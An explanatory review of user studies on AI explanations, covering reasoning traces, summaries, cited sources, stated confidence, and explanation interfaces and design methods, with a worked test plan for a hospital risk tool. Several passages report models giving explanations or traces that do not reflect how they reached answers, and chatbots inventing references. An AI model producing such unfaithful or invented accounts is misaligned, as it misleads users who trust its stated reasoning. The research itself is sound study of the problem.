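According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead of the trace itself. DeepSeek R1's full trace is available. OpenAI's gpt-oss models produce a separate, readable commentary, which Palod and colleagues suspect the models may write afterwards to explain the answer. A user who opens a panel labelled "reasoning" could therefore be reading a summary, a full trace or a separate commentary.

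The texts differed a lot on one maths problem in the study, where R1 had to evaluate an integral and choose from four options. R1's trace showed every step, including doubts about whether a shortcut was valid and a second derivation of it before R1 used it. A summary by another model kept the shortcut but replaced the main calculation with the words "After performing the necessary calculations". A justification, also by another model, gave a tidy proof and noted that the result matched option A. A reader could check the arithmetic in the trace or the justification, but not in the summary.

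None of these texts is guaranteed to be faithful. Palod and colleagues cite experiments showing that models' answers do not always follow from their traces, and that the correctness of a trace is only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. Readers are unlikely to notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw one response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with faithful ones. Several recent experiments have measured whether the text helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones, which it may do even if they can't judge its faithfulness.

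### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues studied the supporting details that chatbots add to their answers by default (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). They call these details explanations but do not assume that the details describe how the model reached the answer.

In a study conducted in June 2024, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of 48 tasks, and people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 tasks, and people accepted the wrong answer in nine of those, with an average confidence of more than 6 out of 7.

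The participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as requests for a step-by-step explanation or for reasons the answer might be wrong. They changed their answer in only three of 47 tasks, but their confidence rose in 19. Some felt more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, although a system can easily repeat a mistake.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's responses came from ChatGPT, and some included an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people could answer correctly without help.

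| What Theta provided | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers were shown on their own, people agreed with the wrong ones more often than the right ones because the questions were misleading. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. About half do, but the wrong answer probably sounds plausible to anyone who knows how large Brazil is.

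Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers, as in earlier experiments with other decision aids. Without sources, explanations raised agreement by 11 percentage points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones. With sources, they raised it by 6.5 points for right answers and 8.7 for wrong ones. Sources were more useful because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Even so, people gave the correct answer only 53% of the time with sources alone, compared with 45% when they saw only Theta's answer.

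An explanation also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a right answer with no explanation or sources, people wrote one 71% of the time, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation. The figures for wrong answers were similar, so the explanation seems to have satisfied people whether or not the answer was right.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one in each of the four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a source were usually misled. They answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may have clicked more, so the links may not account for all of this difference.

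Some participants treated links as a sign of quality, and twenty-nine wrote that they had rejected answers for having no sources. Judging answers by their links worked reasonably well in this study because the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. It would work badly with a chatbot that invents references, and Kim and colleagues cite research that has found invented or inaccurate references in chatbots' answers.

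Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Some participants divided the two figures and noticed the contradiction. People still agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory responses, compared with 83.3% of wrong responses with consistent explanations. But the contradictions arose by accident and involved only three questions, which may have been easier to get right for other reasons.

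### The model's confidence and the reader's

A language model can write just as fluently when its answer is little better than a guess as when the answer is almost certain. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Palod and colleagues, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. It found that people overestimate the answers' accuracy when they see the model's default explanations.

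In a hypothetical example, a model assigns a probability of 60% to each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. Readers who have seen persuasive explanations put the probability at 85%, so they expect 15 mistakes when there are 40. This can happen even if every statement in the explanations is true, because the explanations may leave out how uncertain the model was.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues fits this account. Without sources, an explanation raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.6 to 5.3 out of 7 when Theta was right, and from 4.9 to 5.5 when Theta was wrong.

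One remedy is to have the model state how sure it is, but a designer would have to test the stated figure against the model's actual record before showing it to anyone. Xiong and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, found that models are often overconfident when they put their confidence into words, particularly on tasks that need specialist knowledge.

### Exam answers that were half wrong

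Kim and colleagues tested short explanations of everyday facts, whereas Palod and colleagues tested reasoning traces on problems that most people can't solve. Palod's team wanted participants who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to work out the answer, since people who can solve a problem don't need to read how the AI did it. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes.

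Each person saw eight problems with R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. The study randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, a justification that argued for the answer, or arguments both for and against the answer.

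| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The last column shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepted answers at random would score about zero.

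The paper's results for traces do not support its abstract, which states that traces and justifications made people accept answers regardless of whether they were correct, and that only arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell the difference. People who saw traces accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. They judged about 60% of answers correctly, the same as people who saw arguments for and against. The abstract's claim fits the one-sided justification better, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though by much more for the right ones.

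Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They claim in their introduction that traces and justifications significantly increased it, but in their results it was highest for people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for those who saw traces and 40.9% for those who saw arguments for and against.

The significance tests can't settle the question, because they compare every other format only with the two-sided one. People accepted significantly more wrong answers with a one-sided justification than with arguments for and against (p = 0.017), but not with traces (p = 0.139). No test compares traces with the answer alone, and the abstract's claim depends on that comparison. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the rise in accepted right answers. But it treats all the judgements as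 independent when each person made several, so the real evidence is weaker.

The evidence for the two-sided format is also fragile. In the main analysis, people who saw both sides correctly judged significantly more answers than people who saw the answer alone (p = 0.032). In a simpler comparison in the same paper, the advantage was 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. The study is too small to rank the trace, the summary and the two-sided format reliably.

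The best format also depends on how often the AI is right. If people accepted answers at the rates in the table but the AI were right 80% of the time, they would make the following share of correct judgements:

| What people saw with the answer | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 53% | 57% |
| Reasoning trace | 61% | 69% |
| Reasoning summary | 58% | 63% |
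| One-sided justification | 58% | 68% |
| Arguments for and against | 60% | 65% |

At 80%, the two-sided format does worse than both the trace and the one-sided justification because it leads people to reject more right answers. It could still be the best choice where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as when choosing a drug dose. People would probably adjust to a more accurate AI, so the last column is an illustration of the trade-off, not a forecast.

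Before each answer appeared, participants rated whether they could solve the problem. Those who said they could not were right about the AI's answer 59% of the time with the trace and 47% with the answer alone. Those who said they knew the solution were right 64% of the time with the trace and 80% with the answer alone. They may have found the trace distracting or abandoned a correct view because of it, but the groups are small and people may have misjudged their own knowledge.

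### When people found the trace unhelpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided justification and 57% of the time for R1's trace, even though a different model had written the justification from the problem and the answer alone, without seeing R1's reasoning.

For the group that saw traces, the published percentages are enough to work out how many answers people accepted in each case:

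| Was the trace helpful? | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| No | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer that came with it. Nearly all of the group's success in telling right answers from wrong ones came when people found the trace unhelpful.

People may take a confusing reasoning trace as a sign that the answer is wrong. The answer was wrong in 56% of the cases where people found the trace unhelpful, and in 45% of the others. If confusing traces do help people notice wrong answers, a summary that tidies up the reasoning could make those errors harder to spot. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong. An experiment could distinguish between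 these possibilities by giving some people the original trace of a wrong answer and others a version with the hesitations removed.

### Arguments for and against

A two-sided explanation gives people a reason to doubt the answer without helping them judge whether the doubt is justified. R1's answer to the integral was correct, and its work contained no mistakes. The argument against it only listed mistakes that someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one part of the calculation. A reader who couldn't do the calculation would have had to weigh a specific proof against a list of possible mistakes.

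Even so, people who saw both sides accepted wrong answers 11 points less often, and right answers 6 points less often, than people who saw only the case in favour. Palod and colleagues compare the format to peer review, in which reviewers set out a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides. Si and colleagues had already tried contrasting explanations in a 2024 study of fact-checking.

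The two-sided text included an opposing argument, but it was also up to twice as long as the one-sided justification, since the researchers allowed 250 words for each side. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the opposing argument from the effect of length. A fairer comparison would give the one-sided group 500 words in favour of the answer.

In the earlier experiments by Bansal and colleagues, highlighting evidence for both answers did not make people significantly more accurate. A counterargument helps most when it contains something readers can check. For example, the loan officer could act on the remark that the applicant's payslip is two years old, but could do little with the remark that the model may have misjudged his income.

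### Finding the faulty step

Anyone who uses a trace to check an answer has to find the step that went wrong. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the layout of the reasoning makes this easier. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic.

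GPT-5 solved each problem in six formats, and the researchers kept only the 27 problems it got right in all six. They put a single error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, into some of the solutions and asked participants to find it. A false alarm means a participant reported an error in a solution that had none.

| Format | Favourite of (out of 50) | Found the faulty step | False alarms |
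|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0 | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 11 | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Reusable template, then solution | 7 | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats but check reasoning better in plain text. People missed over 40% of the errors in the format that starts with a plan. The conclusion is less clear for the series of smaller problems, where people found almost as many errors as in plain text.

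The preference is also slight. Only two more people chose the planned format as their favourite than chose plain text, which tied with the series of smaller problems. Plain text did best on several specific questions, including which format made the steps easiest to understand, and people said they would rely on it most when making a decision.

People's impressions were most misleading about false alarms. Participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the format that helped them evaluate reasoning critically, but it produced the highest share of false alarms. Dividing a problem into parts may give readers more places to suspect a mistake. But each person judged each format only once in this task, sometimes with an error and sometimes without, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% may reflect the judgments of only a few people.

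The design may also have made the task easier than it would be in practice. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, so someone who had just read a correct solution could compare it with the next one, whereas a chatbot user normally sees only one. Because GPT-5's original answers were all correct, the study measured how well people find a planted error in otherwise sound reasoning. Mistakes may be harder to isolate in a trace that leads a model to a wrong answer, for instance if the trace starts from a wrong interpretation of the question and is consistent after that.

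Participants also often disagreed when asked to pick the step that led most directly to the answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 for the template format to 0.37 for the most common of several attempts, with plain text at 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can therefore spot a wrong calculation without sharing a clear idea of how the whole argument fits together.

If readers can't agree on which step of a trace is most important, many of them must be misunderstanding the written argument, whether or not it describes what happened inside the model. This is a problem for anyone who reads a trace as an account of what caused the model's answer.

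### Easy to read and useful to check

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared how hard different reasoning traces are to follow. Participants saw five questions about events that happened at the same time, each with a passage of facts, an answer and a reasoning trace. Each of four groups of 25 people saw a different kind of trace and rated it on a five-point scale.

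| Reasoning text | Could follow each step | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| R1's original trace | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of the trace | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation based on the trace | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct steps generated by a fixed procedure | 4.84 | 2.31 |

The last kind came from an algorithm that picked the relevant facts out of the passage, so each step was certain to be correct. This kind was the easiest to follow, while the original traces were the hardest and by far the most frustrating.

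Bhambri and colleagues also trained four smaller language models on each kind of text. Three performed best after training on R1's traces, while the algorithm's correct steps were among the least effective training material. The text that helps a model learn to answer questions can therefore be nearly the opposite of the text people find clear. The researchers conclude that developers should use traces to improve models and write separate explanations for users.

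The ratings don't fully support that advice, because the study did not ask anyone to catch a mistake. In the later experiment with exam problems, by some of the same researchers, people found R1's trace the least helpful text, but they judged R1's answers at least as well with the trace as with a summary. A text that is unpleasant to read can still contain details that reveal a wrong answer.

The study's use of the word "faithfulness" could also mislead. Participants rated whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it agreed with the facts in the passage. Readers can judge both from the text, but even a clear, complete and accurate explanation may not reflect how the model produced its answer.

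### Displays for long traces

Length is the main practical obstacle to reading traces. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small version of R1 whose traces for mathematical questions average over 15,000 tokens (word fragments) each, about the length of a long academic article.

The ReTrace system uses another language model to divide a reasoning trace into phases, such as restating the problem, trying a solution and checking it, and to summarise each part. The user sees the result as nested boxes or a timeline, and can click on any part to read the original words. This avoids the main drawback of a summary on its own, which is that a reader who distrusts a step cannot check it against the original.

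Felder and colleagues chose these two displays after trying three prototypes with four experts. The experts read the summaries first and opened the details only where they wanted to look more closely. The researchers dropped the third display, which connected the steps with arrows, because people found it harder to see what came next.

They then compared the two displays with plain text in a study of 18 people from varied backgrounds. With either display, people understood the model's reasoning more accurately and felt that it took less effort. But understanding a trace means being able to describe the strategy written in it, which someone could do perfectly without noticing that the strategy leads to a wrong answer. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the trace accurately describes the model's internal processes. The labels and summaries also come from a language model, so they could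 contain mistakes that a user who reads only the top level would not see.

Another approach changes the reasoning text itself. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) instructs a language model to write its reasoning as separate steps, each with a goal, the premises it uses and a partial result. Clicking on a premise highlights the earlier steps it depends on. A user who finds a mistake can correct that step, and the model then writes a new answer that keeps the earlier steps and uses the correction.

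Suppose a model works out in three steps whether an applicant can afford a loan. It subtracts his rent from his income, subtracts his other debts, and compares what is left with the monthly payment. If the second step leaves out a car loan, the loan officer can add it without checking the rent again or starting a new conversation. If the car loan clearly makes the payment unaffordable but the model still recommends approval after she adds it, the steps on the screen probably did not determine its answer.

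In Schröppel's tests on mathematical problems, the structured format did not make the model's answers less accurate, and people rated it as more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step text. However, these ratings reflect how capable people felt, and participants in the study by Lim and colleagues felt most capable of critical evaluation with the format that produced the most false alarms. Researchers still need to test whether people can find wrong steps in the structured format.

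An interface may make people more cautious without changing their decisions. PaperTrail, which links the claims in a language model's answer to the evidence for them, lowered people's trust but did not significantly change how much they relied on the answers. People have to open links to check the evidence, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened one.

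## How can an explanation be designed around its reader?

Some researchers have proposed designing explanations by starting with the questions people ask, how they make sense of surprising events, the answer they already have in mind, or what they believe about the task. Product teams that focus on techniques such as LIME and SHAP instead choose a technique first and then look for a way to display its output. A data scientist who gave feedback on a design method in 2021 complained that explainable AI was much hyped but that everyone talked only about those two techniques. Most of the evidence for the reader-first proposals shows that people liked the result, but earlier experiments found that people's liking for an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them.

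### Starting from users' questions

In 2020, a team at a large technology company worked with a hospital on an AI system that predicts a patient's risk of adverse events, such as an unplanned hospital stay. Doctors and nurses would use it to find high-risk patients and adjust their care. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* describes how the team collected users' questions, sorted them, matched them to explanation methods, then designed and revised a screen.

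The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, four of them from the company. Participants first described how they judged patients' risk and what an AI system could do to help. They then listed what they would want to ask it, why, and what a good answer would look like. They came up with 54 questions in total, between three and 12 each.

The reasons behind the questions were as useful as the questions. One participant asked which algorithm made the predictions and why the developers had chosen it. She wanted a short "cheatsheet" of the methodology so that she would know the system's limitations and could better decide when to rely on her own clinical experience. A team that had recorded only her question might have described the neural network without mentioning its weaknesses.

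The team sorted the questions using the categories of the question bank and gave priority to the four most common.

| What users wanted to know | Asked by (of 9) | What the first design showed |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this patient at risk? | 9 | The patient's risk factors, ranked by their contribution to the prediction |
| How can I reduce the risk? | 6 | The factors that would lower the predicted risk most if they changed |
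| What data did the model learn from? | 5 | A pop-up with the source and size of the data, the patients' demographics and the known gaps |
| How well does it work? | 4 | The system's confidence in this prediction, in words and as an error bar |

The last answer doesn't quite fit its question. The people asking wanted to know where the system was weak, for example which groups of patients it worked worse for, rather than its standard accuracy figure. The engineers doubted that general statements about its weaknesses would be reliable or useful, so they showed its confidence in each prediction instead. But a model can make wrong predictions with high confidence for a whole group of patients if its training data included too few of them.

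The team also drew five requirements from the reasons people gave. The screen should help users discover something new about a patient, choose a next step, decide who needs more of their time, judge whether a prediction is reliable, and feel more confident in using the system. The last two can conflict, because someone who discovers that a prediction is unreliable should feel less confident.

When the team checked the design against these requirements, they found a serious fault. To lower a patient's risk, the design suggested changing factors that included a past visit to the emergency department, which is impossible. One participant had said in the interviews that suggestions had to be realistic: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers stopped the algorithm from suggesting a set of factors that nobody can change. With help from medical experts, the team linked many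 of the remaining factors to actions a doctor could take. "Pneumonia risk" now led to information about a vaccine and a way to order it, and "smoking" to programmes that help people quit.

These links do more than save time, because medical guidelines draw on evidence about the effects of treatment, which the model's predictions cannot provide.

The same nine people gave feedback on the design, but the paper leaves out the final system and the last round of user research for commercial reasons. It reports no test of whether staff understood the predictions better or made better decisions. The 21 practitioners who helped develop the method responded well to it, but they all worked for the same company. Still, the case shows that the method is practical and can catch a bad design before release.

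### Starting from how people make sense of events

Asking users for their questions assumes that they know what they need to find out. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) argues that people's understanding also depends on influences they may not notice. It draws on Weick's theory of sensemaking, from the study of organisations, which describes how people build a plausible account of a surprising event. According to the theory, this account depends on people's identity, social setting, reflection on what has happened, own actions, interruptions and the cues they happen to notice. In this theory, people also stop looking once an account is plausible enough to let them get on with their work, even if it is inaccurate.

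In one of the paper's examples, a radiologist uses an AI system to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A saliency map highlights parts of the lungs, but it also highlights marks at the edge of the image. These marks depend on how the X-ray was taken, so the model has learned a false clue. Kaur and colleagues argue that a radiologist who receives the map immediately can easily make up a story that supports the prediction and overlook the marks. They would ask the radiologist to think about what the explanation might be before seeing it.

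One proposal for a diagnostic system is to show the doctor similar patients who had a different diagnosis, along with the facts that the model treated as unimportant. Each member of the care team would review the diagnosis alone before the team discussed it, and doctors would explain why they had overruled the system. These ideas come from organisations that avoid disasters partly by constantly looking for signs of failure.

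The approach assumes a busy reader who works with other people and settles for a good-enough story. That fits the data scientists in the 2024 experiment, who finished much faster with ready-made charts but answered fewer questions correctly. *Sensible AI* uses its examples to illustrate the theory and does not claim that they prove it. It also does not test whether doctors would understand more with a system designed this way, or even like it. The theory's breadth is another problem for designers, because if identity, mood, colleagues and the order of the charts all matter, a team still has to find out which matters most for its product.

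### Testing the user's own idea

People who stop at the first plausible account may need help to test it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that AI systems should usually stop recommending an answer and defending it. Instead, the user would suggest a hypothesis and the system would give evidence for and against it. (This is Tim Miller, not Sarah Miller, who helped to create the question bank.)

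His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights three of seven possible conditions as reasonably likely, without ranking them. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support that diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine another condition in the same way before making the final decision.

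Cognitive forcing also makes people think before they see the AI's answer, but the explanation still covers only that answer. In Miller's design, users can examine any option. The design relies on users being experts with their own ideas and enough time to test them, so Miller recommends it for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes.

Miller supports the idea with Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best decisions came from people who quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to make contrary evidence easy to find, but people may ignore that evidence, as they often ignore explanations. Miller acknowledges this risk and expects his design to take more mental effort than a recommendation.

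The shortlist could also mislead. If the lesion is one of the four conditions the tool does not highlight, the doctor may carefully weigh three wrong answers. Leaving a condition off the list in effect recommends against it, and the doctor is not shown why.

Miller's own evidence is about preference. He reports that when an audience of more than 100 people chose between a friend who gives them an answer and one who comments on their ideas, only three chose the friend who gives an answer. But people who prefer a friend who comments on their ideas in theory may not use software that does the same when they are busy.

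*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence because its experiments measured decisions. People who received evidence for and against hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received recommendations. They also did better than people who saw only an explanation. However, they rejected correct answers slightly more often than the recommendation group. The overall gain in accuracy suggests the extra caution was worthwhile in these tasks. But Miller was testing his own idea, so other teams should try to repeat the result.

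Work since then has mostly developed the idea for medicine. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates a free software package on images of skin cancer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-term clinical case study, repeats the warning that users may prefer a recommendation because it is easier, but argues that the extra effort can be worthwhile when they have time and are accountable for the decision. The 2026 experiment with exam problems tested arguments for and against a language model's answer, and its results were fragile. It did not test Miller's proposal, because participants saw the model's answer from the start.

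### What a 40-minute tutorial could not teach

Le and colleagues used a measure called weight of evidence to decide how strongly each fact supports a hypothesis. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, had earlier built an explanation tool on it:

weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

Here P(e | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the hypothesis h is true, and P(e | not h) is its probability if h is false. Suppose a fever is twice as common in people with flu as in people without it. The weight of a fever is then log 2, or about 0.69, and it adds to the log-odds that the patient has flu:

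log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before the evidence + weight of evidence

The prior probability is how likely a disease is before the evidence is considered. If 5% of patients have flu, a fever raises a patient's probability of flu to about 10%. If half have it, the same fever raises the probability to 67%. People often ignore the prior, so the tool displays it separately from the evidence. The tool can also explain a choice in stages, first showing why the model favours a viral disease over a bacterial one, then why it favours flu over other viral diseases.

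If a model does not calculate these probabilities itself, the tool estimates them from the model's predictions. The weights then describe what the model associates with flu, which may differ from what is common among people who have it.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tried the tool with ten machine-learning practitioners with one to 20 years of experience. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, participants used the tool to explain how a model sorted news articles into six categories, such as business and lifestyle. Most answered the questions successfully. Seven of the ten used the staged explanations to explain accurately why the model had ruled out certain categories. Two participants gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative value of the feature.

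Seven participants spent about a third of the tutorial on prior probabilities but still struggled with them, and most ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. They still answered later questions in which priors mattered, perhaps because the tool displayed the resulting probabilities. So people can use a number correctly on a familiar kind of task without understanding the idea behind it, but they might be misled if the task changed. For example, if the hospital's model were used at a clinic with far fewer high-risk patients, its users would need to understand why the same evidence should now lead to a lower estimate.

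People who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give more accurate answers, including some with little experience. All of them appreciated it, and one went back to its worked example while answering. But everyone received the tutorial, so the study cannot show how much it helped. Careful people may have spent longer on both the tutorial and the questions. The AuPair music study gives better evidence that instruction can work, because it assigned the extra 15 minutes at random.

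The most useful part of the tutorial may have been its checkpoint questions, which showed what people had not understood. When seven out of ten experienced practitioners have trouble with the same idea, a designer should try changing the display before making the tutorial longer. For example, the tool could show that, before taking fever into account, five in every 100 patients had flu. A nurse or a loan applicant is also unlikely to sit through 40 minutes of instruction.

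### Starting from what people already believe

MIND-X is meant to avoid the need for instruction by explaining an AI's output in terms that people already use. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it on fake product reviews. The method has six steps. A team chooses an AI model, finds out how users think about the task, and has a language model write explanations in those terms. The team then decides what the explanations should achieve, adapts them to that purpose and tests them on people.

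The researchers asked ten people, all with university degrees, to judge real and fake reviews while thinking aloud. They tended to trust short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and were suspicious of long descriptions, contradictions, studio-quality photos and repeated advice to buy. The researchers put these beliefs into instructions for ChatGPT, which decided whether a review was fake and linked its decision to at least two or three such cues. In a second set of instructions, the researchers asked it to turn the result into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" for shoppers.

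In the test, 166 online shoppers compared ChatGPT's written explanations of six reviews with versions that highlighted important words. They rated the two on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better). Average ratings favored the text on every measure, from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction.

This is strong evidence that people preferred the text, but the ratings are weak evidence of what they understood. Satisfaction and understandability ratings had a correlation of 0.99, so people were probably giving a single overall verdict. Whether they could judge reviews more accurately was not tested. ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so believing it never misled anyone.

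The comparison does not test the method's central idea either. The highlighted words came from a different AI model, and no group saw explanations that ChatGPT wrote without the interview findings. Shoppers may have preferred the text because it was written in sentences, whether or not it reflected their beliefs about fake reviews.

### Can an explanation be both convincing and faithful?

The main objection to this approach is that a reason can match what readers believe without being the reason for the AI's output. If ChatGPT wrongly labels a customer's long, enthusiastic review as fake, it can give the reason that the review sounds like advertising. Shoppers who already distrust long reviews will probably agree, whereas an explanation that seemed odd to them might have made them reread the review.

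In one published example, a reviewer claimed to have bought a toy for a daughter at Christmas and for a son's birthday. ChatGPT's explanation presented this as a contradiction, "as if two reviews were stitched together". The review was fake, but a parent could easily buy the same toy twice. The reason sounds convincing but is weak, and the study doesn't establish that it influenced ChatGPT's decision.

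The beliefs can also be wrong. One of the ten interviewees had assumed that fake reviews were long and polished, then learned that they often weren't. An explanation that uses a mistaken belief may strengthen it. Sensemaking theory predicts the same risk, because people who already have a plausible account see no need to look for an accurate one.

Naveed and colleagues recognise the problem, but reply that a faithful explanation is also dangerous if nobody can understand it, because it gives a false impression of openness. Participants found the highlighted words arbitrary, even though the method behind them was meant to reflect the model's calculations. The researchers therefore propose judging both whether an explanation fits how the model reached its decision and whether it fits evidence that people can check. They also suggest combining written reasons with highlighted passages so readers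 can compare the two.

That is a good standard, but their study measured neither part of it. They also argue that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to make sense of an explanation. This may be true, but it means people can make sense of a false explanation. One could test this explanation by deleting the sentence about the son's birthday and asking ChatGPT to classify the review again. If ChatGPT still classified the review as fake, the supposed contradiction was probably not essential to the original classification.

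Miller would answer the objection by showing the evidence against each option as well as the evidence for it. This gives readers a reason to doubt a convincing story, if the evidence on both sides is accurate. The hospital team's method offers another answer. It used people's questions to decide what to explain but took the reasons from the model. A designer can safely adapt the topic, order and vocabulary to the reader, but choosing reasons because readers will find them familiar is much riskier.

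### A plan for testing the hospital system

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its new screen helps nurses decide which patients to call. The following plan, with invented numbers, tests the nurses' decisions and understanding, regardless of whether they like the screen.

| Part of the plan | What the researchers would do |
|---|---|
| The user's task | Give nurses the records of 40 past patients and ask which ones they would call. The researchers know who later had an unplanned hospital stay. |
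| Understanding | Remove the explanations and show new patients. Nurses predict how the risk score would change if one fact changed, and identify patients about whom the model lacks important information. |
| Comparison | Randomly assign nurses to see the risk score and confidence alone, the same with a standard SHAP chart, or the same with the new explanations. |
| Cases in which the AI is wrong | Include ten real errors: five patients with low scores who went into hospital and five with high scores who did not. |

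Comparison with the group that gets no explanations shows whether explanations help at all. Comparison with the group that gets the SHAP chart shows whether designing explanations around nurses' questions was worth the effort, which the MIND-X study could not establish. Before the test, engineers should change the listed risk factors in some records and run the model again to check whether those factors affect the score.

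Old records are an imperfect standard for judging errors, because calls from a nurse may have kept some high-risk patients out of hospital. The researchers should therefore ask experienced clinicians to review the ten supposed errors.

They also need to adjust the results, because the test contains far more errors than nurses would see at work. Suppose that in ordinary use, 20 of every 1,000 patients have a low score but later go into hospital, while 820 have a low score and do not. The explanations make nurses more likely to call patients in both groups:

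| Patients with a low score | Number | Called without explanations | Called with new explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later went into hospital | 20 | 4 (20%) | 8 (40%) |
| Did not go into hospital | 820 | 41 (5%) | 66 (8%) |

If nothing else changes, nurses reach four more patients who need help and make 25 unnecessary calls, or about six unnecessary calls for each extra patient. In the test, with five missed patients and 20 whose low scores were correct, the same percentages would mean less than one unnecessary call for each extra patient. Before it sees the results, the hospital should decide how many unnecessary calls it can accept.
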